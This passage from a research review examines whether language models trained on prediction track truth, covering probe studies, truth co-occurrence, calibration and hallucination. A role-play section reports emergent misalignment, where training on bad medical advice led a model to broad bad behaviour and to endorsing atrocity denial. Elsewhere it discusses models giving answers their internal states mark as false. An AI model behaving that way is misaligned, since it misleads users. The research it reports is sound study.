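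In one version of the data, A and B used the true interpretation of every operator at least 80% of the time, and C used it at most 20% of the time. For the fourth operator, the network predicted mostly true answers for G, which had been truthful on the other three, and mostly false ones for D, which had been untruthful on them. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two of the four operators, with little overlap. The network predicted false answers even for G, because the source G most resembled was wrong about the fourth operator. The network had seen true answers for that operator in both versions, but only in the first version did sources that were truthful about one operator tend to be truthful about the others.

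Joshi and colleagues also used probes to look for the true and false answers in the network's internal states just before it answered. The probes could read the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96% of the time, whichever source the equation came from. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation succeeded at most 48% of the time. The network therefore seems to compute both answers and then choose between them. Computing both suits the data, because no source was completely truthful or untruthful and a good forecast had to give each answer some probability.

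However, the experiment does not show that prediction favours truth over falsehood. The researchers chose at random which interpretation counted as true, so a network would have learned the same kind of grouping if they had swapped the labels. The network learned which sources agree with one another. In real text, conspiracy theorists who share a style and a set of beliefs would form a persona just as easily.

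The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca, a language model that had been further trained to follow instructions, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions. Human judges rated 58% of its answers to unrelated questions as truthful, up from 32% before the fine-tuning. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning strengthened a persona the model already had, but say they don't know which features define that persona or whether those features have anything to do with truth. Many of the questions rest on a false assumption, so the model could have improved partly by learning to answer "no".

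### The value of a hidden truth bit

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied the problem without style or named sources. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. If so, a system can predict text better by checking each statement against what it has stored.

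The artificial data consists of sequences with two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random, as in "France, Oslo, Japan, Lima". A single hidden bit thus determines whether the whole sequence is true.

We can calculate how much this bit helps in predicting the last attribute. Suppose there are 1,024 possible attributes, ρ is 0.9, and the predictor has memorised the correct attribute for every subject.

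- If the predictor ignores the bit, it should give the correct attribute a probability of about 0.9 and each of the others about 0.0001. Its loss is 0.15 bits on true sequences and nearly always 13.3 bits on random ones, for an average of about 1.47 bits.
- If the predictor knows the bit, it has no loss on true sequences. On random ones it gives every attribute the same probability and loses 10 bits. The average is 1 bit.

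Knowing the bit saves about 0.47 bits. As the number of possible attributes grows, the saving approaches the entropy of the hidden bit:

saving = ρ × log 1/ρ + (1 − ρ) × log 1/(1 − ρ)

This follows from the rule that the saving from a cue equals the information it carries about the outcome. A random attribute is almost never the correct one, so the last attribute reveals the bit almost completely. The saving is therefore nearly equal to the bit's entropy, which is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, 0.47 bits when ρ is 0.9, and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. The predictor never observes the bit, but it can infer it almost perfectly by checking whether the first attribute is correct.

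### Comparing the stored answer with the stated one

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a transformer with a single layer can make this check. When the network reaches "Japan" in the example, attention averages information from "France", "Paris" and "Japan". The trained weights turn "France" into a signal for its stored attribute, Paris, minus a signal for France itself. They turn "Paris" into a signal for France minus one for Paris. If the stated attribute matches the stored one, these signals largely cancel. If the text has "Oslo" instead of "Paris", they do not, and the resulting vector is longer.

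The network then normalises every vector, rescaling it to a standard length. The leftover signals from a mismatch take up part of that length, so the signal for Tokyo shrinks. Suppose that after a true pair, Tokyo's score exceeds the score of each of 511 other attributes by 8, which converts to a probability of 0.85. If a mismatch halves the lead to 4, Tokyo's probability drops to 0.10. The network gives its stored answer a lower probability because the previous statement contradicted another stored answer.

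In this simplified network, a linear probe can separate true from false statements only after normalisation. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this for the arrangement of weights described here and observed the same effect in a one-layer network in which they trained all the weights.

That network learned in two phases. With ρ at 0.99 and 512 subjects, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of examples. It then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even after a false statement, although the next attribute would be random. A probe began to distinguish true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the network became less confident in its predictions on the false ones. This order makes sense because the network cannot compare a statement with a fact it has not stored.

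The separation still appeared when only one sequence in a thousand was false, although it took longer. At that rate, tracking the hidden bit improves prediction by just 0.011 bits per sequence. When every sequence was true, networks with trainable attention developed no such separation. The theoretical analysis suggests that they learn to ignore the earlier pair because it no longer helps them predict. These networks therefore learned to detect false statements only when the training data contained some.

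The researchers also trained small transformers on pairs of English sentences, either both true or both false, and saw the same two phases. Each network learned about a single kind of fact, such as where people work. The researchers left open whether a network that learned many kinds of fact would use one internal state to mark falsehood in all of them, as Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief-like representation.

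### Signs of the mechanism in pre-trained models

If larger language models have learned that false statements tend to appear together, false statements in a prompt should make them less confident of a correct answer. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. They then calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for true and false statements, and added three times that difference to the states in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the model's output depends on the direction of that difference in its internal states.

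They also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved during training. Each test gave the model four statements, the last of them incomplete, with the earlier ones either all true or all false:

| Training step | Last statement completed correctly | Extra entropy of the forecast after false statements | Probe's ability to tell true contexts from false ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
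|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the two phases overlap, perhaps because new facts kept appearing throughout training. The researchers found no sign that normalisation separates true statements from false ones in this model. The separation instead builds up gradually over many layers, so the large model probably uses a different mechanism, or several.

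These results fit the hypothesis, but they could also arise because a model becomes less confident after any improbable text, and a false statement is improbable for a model that has stored the fact. The artificial data does not separate falsehood from improbability either. As Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, "truth" in that data is the attribute that most often follows the subject. If 70% of quiz sheets named Sydney as Australia's capital, a network of this kind would store "Sydney" and treat "Canberra" as the mismatch.

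Real quiz sheets also show how each contestant answered other questions. The minority who write "Canberra" probably do better on the easy questions, which most people get right. A predictor that estimates each contestant's reliability could therefore learn that people who write "Canberra" tend to answer other questions correctly, even though "Canberra" is the less common answer. This requires the persona hypothesis to hold, as well as stored facts, and it works only if most people get enough of the other questions right.

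### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is a claim about text, so researchers can check it against a corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels each mention of an event by whether the event happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions whose labels were certain, of which 2.09% were certain-false. Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false with probability 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected by chance.

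This clustering is statistically clear but would hardly help a predictor. If one mention is certain-false, the chance that another in the same article is also certain-false rises only from 2.1% to 4.3%. By the same calculation as for other cues, one mention's label gives about 0.0003 bits of information about another's. If all the labels in an article always matched, it would give 0.15 bits, about 500 times as much. A predictor could combine evidence from the 24 or so mentions in an average article, but each one adds very little.

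A more basic problem is that the labels describe how the text presents an event, not whether the text is true. Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge each event only from the text and ignore outside knowledge. "Certain-false" means the text presents the event as not having happened, usually with words such as "did not" or "prevent". In one of their examples, a driver applied the brakes "but was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" is certain-false, although the sentence may be true.

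The labels come from an older scheme, which Saurí (2008) explains the same way in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*. An event is a "counterfact" if the text presents it as not having happened, as in "The size of the contingent was not disclosed." Saurí also discusses a report in which Slobodan Milošević's son said that his father had been murdered. Some readers would take this as fact and others as utterly false, but the labels record only how the text and the people it quotes present the event, regardless of what readers believe.

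By these rules, "The Moon landings took place in a studio" describes an event that certainly happened, if the writer states it without qualification. The figures therefore show that events described as not having happened cluster in the same articles, as one would expect in an account of a failed rescue or a cancelled tour, but they are not evidence about false assertions. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the texts as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who assembled the original collection, say in *MAVEN* that they are Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's editors remove false assertions, so clusters of them are less likely to be found there.

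The hypothesis may still be true. A forum full of conspiracy theories plausibly contains more false statements per page than an encyclopedia does. To measure the effect, researchers would have to check the statements in many kinds of text against outside evidence and calculate how much one false statement raises the chance of another. The networks that learned from one false sequence in a thousand suggest that even a small benefit can be enough, but in those sequences the two attributes were always both correct or both random.

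### Random errors and consistent ones

In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, each subject has one correct attribute, and errors are spread across hundreds of incorrect ones. Many real errors are more systematic. People who get Australia's capital wrong mostly choose Sydney, and a pupil who has misunderstood a rule of algebra makes the same mistake in every exercise.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random errors with coherent ones. He trained transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each presented once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the random condition, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary mistake, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, it followed the same false rule for every problem of a given type, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. He then measured the probability the trained transformers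 gave each solution.

Researchers usually test for a preference for correct answers by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This exaggerates the preference when errors can take several forms. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.05 to each of ten possible errors. The correct solution is more likely than any single error, but the errors together are just as likely as the correct solution.

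Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that his program could have generated for a problem, 12 on average:

share = probability of the correct solution / (probability of the correct solution + total probability of the possible errors)

A share of 50% means that the network has no preference. For the random errors, the two methods gave very different results:

| Network size (weights) | Correct solution beats one random error | Summed share, random errors | Summed share, consistent false rule |
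|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% of problems | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these networks preferred correct solutions to random errors. The low shares of the smaller ones do not mean that they preferred errors, because small networks spread some probability over wrong strings they have never seen, which lowers their share. In a related test, a network with 3.5 million weights had a share of only 64% even after training on correct solutions alone. At 86 million weights, the result was almost the same on a second set of problems (59.4%), where the preference already appeared at 12 million weights.

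When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, no network gave the correct solution the higher probability in more than half of the problems. The shares were slightly below 50% partly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among problems whose two solutions had equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Consistent substitutions in Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. When half the training paragraphs had every "France" changed to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and other names changed too, the networks gave the original a higher probability than the altered version in only 46% to 49% of cases. Comparing pairs is fair here because each original has only one false version.

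When the false rule was more common than the correct one, networks followed the false rule. In a test with the smallest network, the false solution won 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the training examples, and 90% when it made up 80%.

Log loss explains most of this pattern. If half the solutions to a problem are correct, the best forecast gives the correct solution a probability of 50%, whatever form the errors take. A network that gave it 59% and the errors 41% would have a loss about 0.02 bits higher per solution. The score therefore cannot reward the preference against random errors on these problems. That preference must come from how networks learn, perhaps because a rule that covers thousands of solutions is easier to learn than thousands of unrelated errors.

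Part of the preference may also come from the measurement. The share leaves out any string not on the list of possible errors. If a network gave errors half its probability but put 30% of that half on malformed strings, its share would be about 59% even though it had no preference. Krestnikov acknowledges that his checks do not rule out every bias in networks trained on contradictory solutions.

Someone using a language model may see only its most probable answer. If the errors in the training data are scattered, that answer can be true even if the model only reproduces the frequencies in the data. Suppose 80% of texts get a date wrong, with their errors spread evenly over eight other dates. Each wrong date then has a probability of 10%, and the correct one, at 20%, is still the most likely. When Krestnikov's largest networks wrote out their most probable solution at each step, the one trained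 with random errors solved 53% of new problems, compared with 36% for the one trained with the false rule.

### Errors that a network can predict

Krestnikov at first explained the preference by compression. A predictor with a low log loss can encode its training text in few bits. Correct solutions compress better than random errors because they all follow one compact set of rules, while random errors have to be stored one by one. Training might therefore favour the correct solutions. If this were right, the preference for a correct rule over a false one should grow with the amount of information needed to store the false rule.

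He tested this with false rules that add a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct solution's share in the largest network rose from 56% to 72% against the one error in the training data, but fell from 56% to 51% against all the errors the table allowed. The apparent preference for the correct solution came from networks that had not learned the table and so split their probability among its entries. A test with several competing false rules failed in the same way, and he withdrew the claim that the experiments show compression at work.

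A further experiment varied how easily a network could predict which error would appear. Krestnikov used larger networks, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, and measured every version against the same list of possible errors. In the predictable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets was added to the correct answer to make the false one. For example, if a 7 meant adding 4, the false answer to 7 × 8 would be 60.

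For networks with 474 million weights, the correct solution's share was 54.9% when errors were random and 43.4% when the digit determined them. When the error depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. When the error depended on all the numbers in a way that the networks never learned, the share was 54.8%, almost the same as with random errors. The larger networks also showed the contrast between random and predictable errors.

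The evidence that the networks had come to favour the errors is mixed. The correct solution's share below 50% suggests that they had, but it still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the error that the digit selected. The rest of the shortfall came from other errors on the list. The networks may have moved towards the false system, or they may only have become less sure of the correct answer, and Krestnikov's saved results can't show which. The two versions also used different problems, so the networks may not have been equally good at the arithmetic.

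The networks did favor the correct solution over one consistent false rule, the table with a single entry, which always added the same number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% in the largest network in that test and 62.6% in the smallest. Consistency alone therefore does not determine whether networks favor the truth over a false rule. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

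### What separates a truth from a consistent falsehood

Krestnikov measured only what the networks produced, and a share of 50% is compatible with tracking the truth. A network that gives half its probability to the correct solution and half to the one from the false rule must be able to work out both, as Joshi and colleagues' network did with its two answers. But it doesn't need to label either as true. If teachers used one rule and a forum used the other, a network would predict better by learning which source used which, but it could swap the labels "true" and "false" without changing any prediction.

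Training on text prediction rewards a system for learning any regularity that improves its forecasts. Telling true statements from false ones helps when errors are unsystematic, as misremembered dates mostly are, because only the correct answer recurs. It also helps when errors cluster by source, as on a careless contestant's quiz sheet, because recognising one error helps to predict the next. But systematic falsehoods are regularities too, so training also rewards a predictor for learning that people often write "Sydney" when naming Australia's capital, and for learning the whole doctrine of a group whose members repeat the same false claims.

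A falsehood can be consistent with itself and still conflict with other things people write. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 10 for 2(3 + 4), but anyone who adds the numbers in the brackets first gets 14. Krestnikov built such cross-checks into problems with a consistent false rule. The correct solution then won 71% of comparisons in the smallest network, up from 47%, and 60% in the largest, up from 51%. The size of the effect is uncertain because he measured it only by comparing pairs, but the result suggests that links to other subjects can give the truth an advantage it lacks when the two rules appear in isolation.

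Ordinary texts on different subjects often depend on the same facts. Sunset tables, airline timetables and accounts of phone calls between Sydney and London all fit a round Earth, although none of them is about its shape. A system that predicts these texts can use one model of the Earth for all of them. Members of a flat-Earth forum can also agree with one another about the horizon and photographs from space, but the system needs a flat-Earth model only to predict the forum.

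## What large language models' internal states and answers show

Researchers can study a large language model trained on ordinary text by writing statements they know to be true or false, then examining the model's internal states as it processes them or its answers to questions about them. The most relevant results come from models that have only been pre-trained, because a chatbot's further training may reward truth directly.

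### Probes trained on labelled statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true. Examples include the true statement that Tripoli is in Libya and the false one that Alan Turing invented the power loom. They fed the statements to OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook, and recorded its internal vector at the last token of each. They then trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using only these vectors. To check that it had learned something general, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and the results were fairly impressive.

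Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a pre-trained model with 33 billion weights, and the probes again did well. The original statements contained few negations, so the researchers also tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
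|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81% to 83% | 72% to 77% |
| Negated statements | 37% to 41% | 43% to 56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other subject | 53% to 60% | 57% to 63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a sentence and its negation the same way. It would be wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original, and would score about 18% on the negated facts. The actual probes scored higher than that but below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature other than truth that accompanies it in the training statements. One candidate is how well the words fit together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" fit together just as well in the negated sentence.

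### Using consistency instead of labels

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's representation of truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They relied on the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false. Their probe reads the model's internal states for both sentences and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each, *p* for the statement and *q* for its negation. Training minimises this loss:

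loss = (1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the two numbers should add up to 1. The second penalises noncommittal answers, such as 0.5 for both sentences. A probe that gives both sentences 0.9 has a loss of 1.45, one that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Because the formula contains no labels, the probe can only sort sentences into two groups, and someone else must decide which group is true. Its accuracy therefore can't fall below 50%. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving towards 1 and 0, however uncertain the model is, so its outputs don't measure the model's confidence.

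Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%. The exception was GPT-J, at 62.1%. It was the only model they tested with the now-standard design for predicting the next token. On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes reached a loss close to zero but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In two of the three layers they examined, the probes had learned to detect negation, giving sentences without "not" an average score of at least 0.97 and sentences with it at most 0.04. This satisfies both parts of the loss because every pair contains one sentence of each kind. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the two groups of vectors separately, but that didn't hide the negations in these sentences.

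A better disguise might solve that problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann make the deeper objection that consistency can't single out truth. If most people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a probe that detects common belief would give this statement a number near 1 and its negation a number near 0. Its loss would be almost perfect even though the statement is false. The same applies to many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners.

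Even with labeled statements, it is hard to tell whether a probe detects truth or common belief, because the two coincide for most statements that researchers can label with confidence. When a label reflects a common misconception, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. Adding known misconceptions to the test would separate truth from popular opinion but not from expert opinion, because researchers would rely on experts to identify the misconceptions.

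### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that neither accuracy nor consistency is enough alone, which is why their standard for a belief-like state has four parts:

- Accuracy: the state is usually right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. These include the locations of large cities but not free will or string theory.
- Coherence: the state respects logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks the negation as false. It treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and it also covers sentences joined by "and" or "or".
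- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for every subject.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs are coherent even when nobody knows the answer. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities a model assigns to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder, because the belief's effect depends on what else the system is doing. Accurate beliefs would help both a system that aimed to inform its readers and one that aimed to deceive them, but the two would write different things.

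In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a model uses information about truth in a task where truth should matter. They took the average difference between the model's vectors for true and false statements as a candidate "truth direction", then asked the model whether a statement was true while shifting its vectors along that direction. If the answers get systematically worse, the model was relying on the direction, so the method tests whether the model uses the information as well as whether it has it. The direction seemed to differ even between statements that a city is in a country and statements that it is not. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity, the idea that a model represents truth the same way across different kinds of statements.

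### Probes that allow a third answer

A probe that labels every statement "true" or "false" has no correct label for statements the model has stored nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third label, "neither". They assembled about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, some only pre-trained and others trained further as chatbots.

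Their probe, sAwMIL, combines three linear probes, one for each answer, and converts their scores into three probabilities. It also reads the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, whereas most earlier probes read only the last. "The city of Riga is in Latvia." can't be judged true or false before the word "Latvia", and the vector for the full stop may not contain that judgement. The researchers compared sAwMIL with two-way probes that could abstain when their scores were ambiguous. The two-way probes often labelled invented statements true or false with confidence. sAwMIL made fewer such errors and transferred best to subjects it had not trained on.

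The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites. A measure of how many dimensions they span averaged 1.93 out of a possible 2, whereas it would be close to 1 if they lay on a single line. This makes sense if a model represents a lack of stored support for a claim differently from stored evidence against it.

To test whether models use information about truth, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad edited the vector just before the ending of a sentence, pushing it towards or away from "true". They measured how this changed the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. They counted only the difference between the two changes, because a push that made every ending more likely would have nothing to do with truth. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations of the unexplained variation for sAwMIL's direction, and 0.16 for the kind of average difference that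 Marks and Tegmark had used. So the models both contain and use this information. But the push comes before there is a complete statement to judge, so it may affect whether the model gives its stored answer rather than how it judges a finished claim.

The "neither" results might simply reflect the probe detecting unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that someone should check whether invented names are a good stand-in for real gaps in a model's knowledge. Their main figures average pre-trained models and chatbots together, so they don't isolate the effect of training only to predict.

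Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained probes on the vectors in each layer and on single attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering their internal states along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. The models met the uniformity criterion when the probes' training data was diverse. Training on many subjects can help a probe find a pattern they share. A probe trained only on cities may instead pick up a pattern peculiar to cities, which could explain some of the earlier failures to generalise.

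Even a direction that works across subjects may change with context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that the text before a statement changes the direction that represents its truth, and changes it more when that text contradicts what the model has stored. A probe trained on isolated sentences may therefore be less reliable on a sentence in the middle of a document. The study measured what information the model's internal states contain, not whether the model uses it.

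*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), which examined when models take back a wrong answer, provides some of the clearest evidence that models use these internal states. According to probes, the models tended to represent the answers they stood by as correct and those they retracted as incorrect, even when this didn't match the facts. Steering a model towards "correct" made it less likely to retract, and steering it towards "incorrect" made it much more likely to. A model steered towards "incorrect" also tended to write more information about its answer, such as a person's birthplace, instead of stopping. The state can therefore be wrong and still guide what the model does, as one would expect of a belief.

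### Speaking in character

Someone playing Charles Darwin can say that light travels through an invisible ether without believing it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether chatbots can also play a character without believing what they say. They had two models that were trained further after pretraining, Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct and Qwen 3 8B, play 15 historical characters. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims that the character would probably have accepted and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

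They used a truth probe with a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also ran two tests of behaviour. In one, the model had already asserted a claim and then faced the challenge "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, it answered a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for the larger model:

| Training | Shift in probe score towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
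|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The deeper character training taught the model to prefer in-character answers to its own usual ones and to describe itself as the character. The last row instead concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on many subjects. The probe score in that row covers only false claims that deny atrocities or endorse those responsible, while the other two figures also cover other topics.

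When challenged, the model trained on 300 answers stood by 65% of the true claims that its character would have accepted, so it did not simply give way every time. It could therefore talk like Darwin while its internal states still marked Darwin's errors as false, much like the predictor that writes "a studio" on the Moon-landing forum. With deeper training, the internal states also began to change, most clearly in the larger model.

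Sturgeon and colleagues didn't steer the models along the probe's direction, so their study shows that the models contain the information and behave in related ways, but not that they use it. Claims with higher probe scores were more likely to survive a challenge, but the correlation was only 0.21. They also warn that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Both models were already chatbots, so earlier training may have taught them to keep a role separate from the facts.

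### When a model's answer and its internal state disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied disagreements between probes and answers in two older pre-trained models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. When asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, for instance, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 while a probe classifies that answer as wrong. Some researchers had described such cases as lying. For GPT-J, the two methods had these accuracies:

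| Questions | Model's own answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True or false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

In most disagreements, either the probe or the model had low confidence. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only for the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors. On the science questions, combining the two worked better than using either alone, so each had information the other lacked.

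The probe also had an unfair advantage because it had learned from many labelled examples, while the model had seen none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on the last two sets of questions and lost by 1.7 on the first. So the original models' vectors contained information about which answers were right that their outputs only partly reflected. These experiments did not test whether the models used this information for anything else.

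### Forecasting what people would write

A predictor that tracks the truth may still output a falsehood because it predicts what someone would write, as in the example of the Moon-landing forum. Suppose that 60% of web pages on the subject say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A model set to always output its most probable answer will give the false one every time, unless the prompt suggests a better source, such as an astronomy textbook. A false answer from a pre-trained model is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't track the truth.

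TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, measures how often models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that language models reproduce errors from their training data.

The test is now less informative about the strongest models. FutureAGI (2026), a company that evaluates AI systems, calls the test's multiple-choice versions "essentially saturated" for these models. The leaderboard site LLM Stats lists only 17 models, with a top score of 77.5% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE-instruct. Neither source provides much evidence about systems trained only to predict, because developers trained most of the named models further. The questions have also been public for years, so newer models may have seen the answers.

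### Whether confidence matches accuracy

If a pre-trained model's probabilities carry information about the truth, its confidence should match its accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. Log loss encourages calibration. The pre-trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter.

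Answers in free text are harder to assess because a model can express one answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different words, and training scores each token separately. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether models are nonetheless calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 were Paris, they took Paris as the model's answer and 70% as its confidence.

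They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with between half a billion and about 70 billion weights, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either a word or a full sentence. Model size made little difference, even below a billion weights.

The proposed explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. Its loss would fall by about 0.03 bits per question if, on those questions, it lowered the total probability of its top answer, across all wordings, to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pre-training finds the adjustments that are easy for a network to learn.

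This kind of adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely each meaning is. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. On grade-school mathematics problems, the models whose answers the add-on predicted best were also the best calibrated. When models reasoned step by step, the final answer was hard to predict in advance, and the models were no longer well calibrated on mathematics. The pre-trained models were underconfident in these cases. On the grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples.

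These results suggest that pre-trained models have internal information about the meaning of an answer before they generate its wording. But a model can be well calibrated without having knowledge. For example, one that gave each day of the year a probability of 1/365 as a stranger's birthday would be perfectly calibrated without any information about the stranger.

The explanation also assumes that the test questions resemble part of the training data. For trivia, the texts that discuss a question usually get it right, and each prompt began with five examples that made it look like a quiz. A model trained on the quiz sheets in which 70% of contestants named Sydney as Australia's capital could predict contestants' answers with perfect calibration and still be wrong about the capital. So good calibration on trivia shows that a model's confidence tracks the truth where its training text is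 usually accurate.

### Falsehoods that good prediction requires

People call it hallucination when a language model states a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would cause it even if every sentence in the training data were true. They first turn a language model into a test of validity. Someone shows it a mixture of true statements and random false ones, half of each, and counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's own rate of false statements satisfies:

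rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate of the test − (number of valid responses / number of false ones) − δ

The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible false responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training data. If δ is not zero, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the log loss, so training should make δ small.

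If a model has never read about a person, and the texts it learned from always give a date when stating a birthday, the best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the right one, and its error rate is 1/2. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the model's statements about that birthday will be false, as we would expect from random guessing.

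Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often such cases arise. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, corrections in the exact theorem lower this bound to about 18%, minus δ.

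Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. A program with a database of questions and a calculator could answer any question they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict text poorly, because it would often say "I don't know" where people writing about a birthday usually give a date. A language model that never hallucinates must be badly calibrated.

A model can also give false answers because it lacks information, not only because it predicts misconceptions. In the Great Wall example, the model may have an internal state that marks its answer as false, whereas in the birthday example it lacks the information and its probabilities correctly reflect that. The falsehood appears only when someone draws a single date from those probabilities, so that a date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is stated as fact. The chatbot DeepSeek-V3 gave a different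 wrong date for Kalai's birthday on each of three attempts, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

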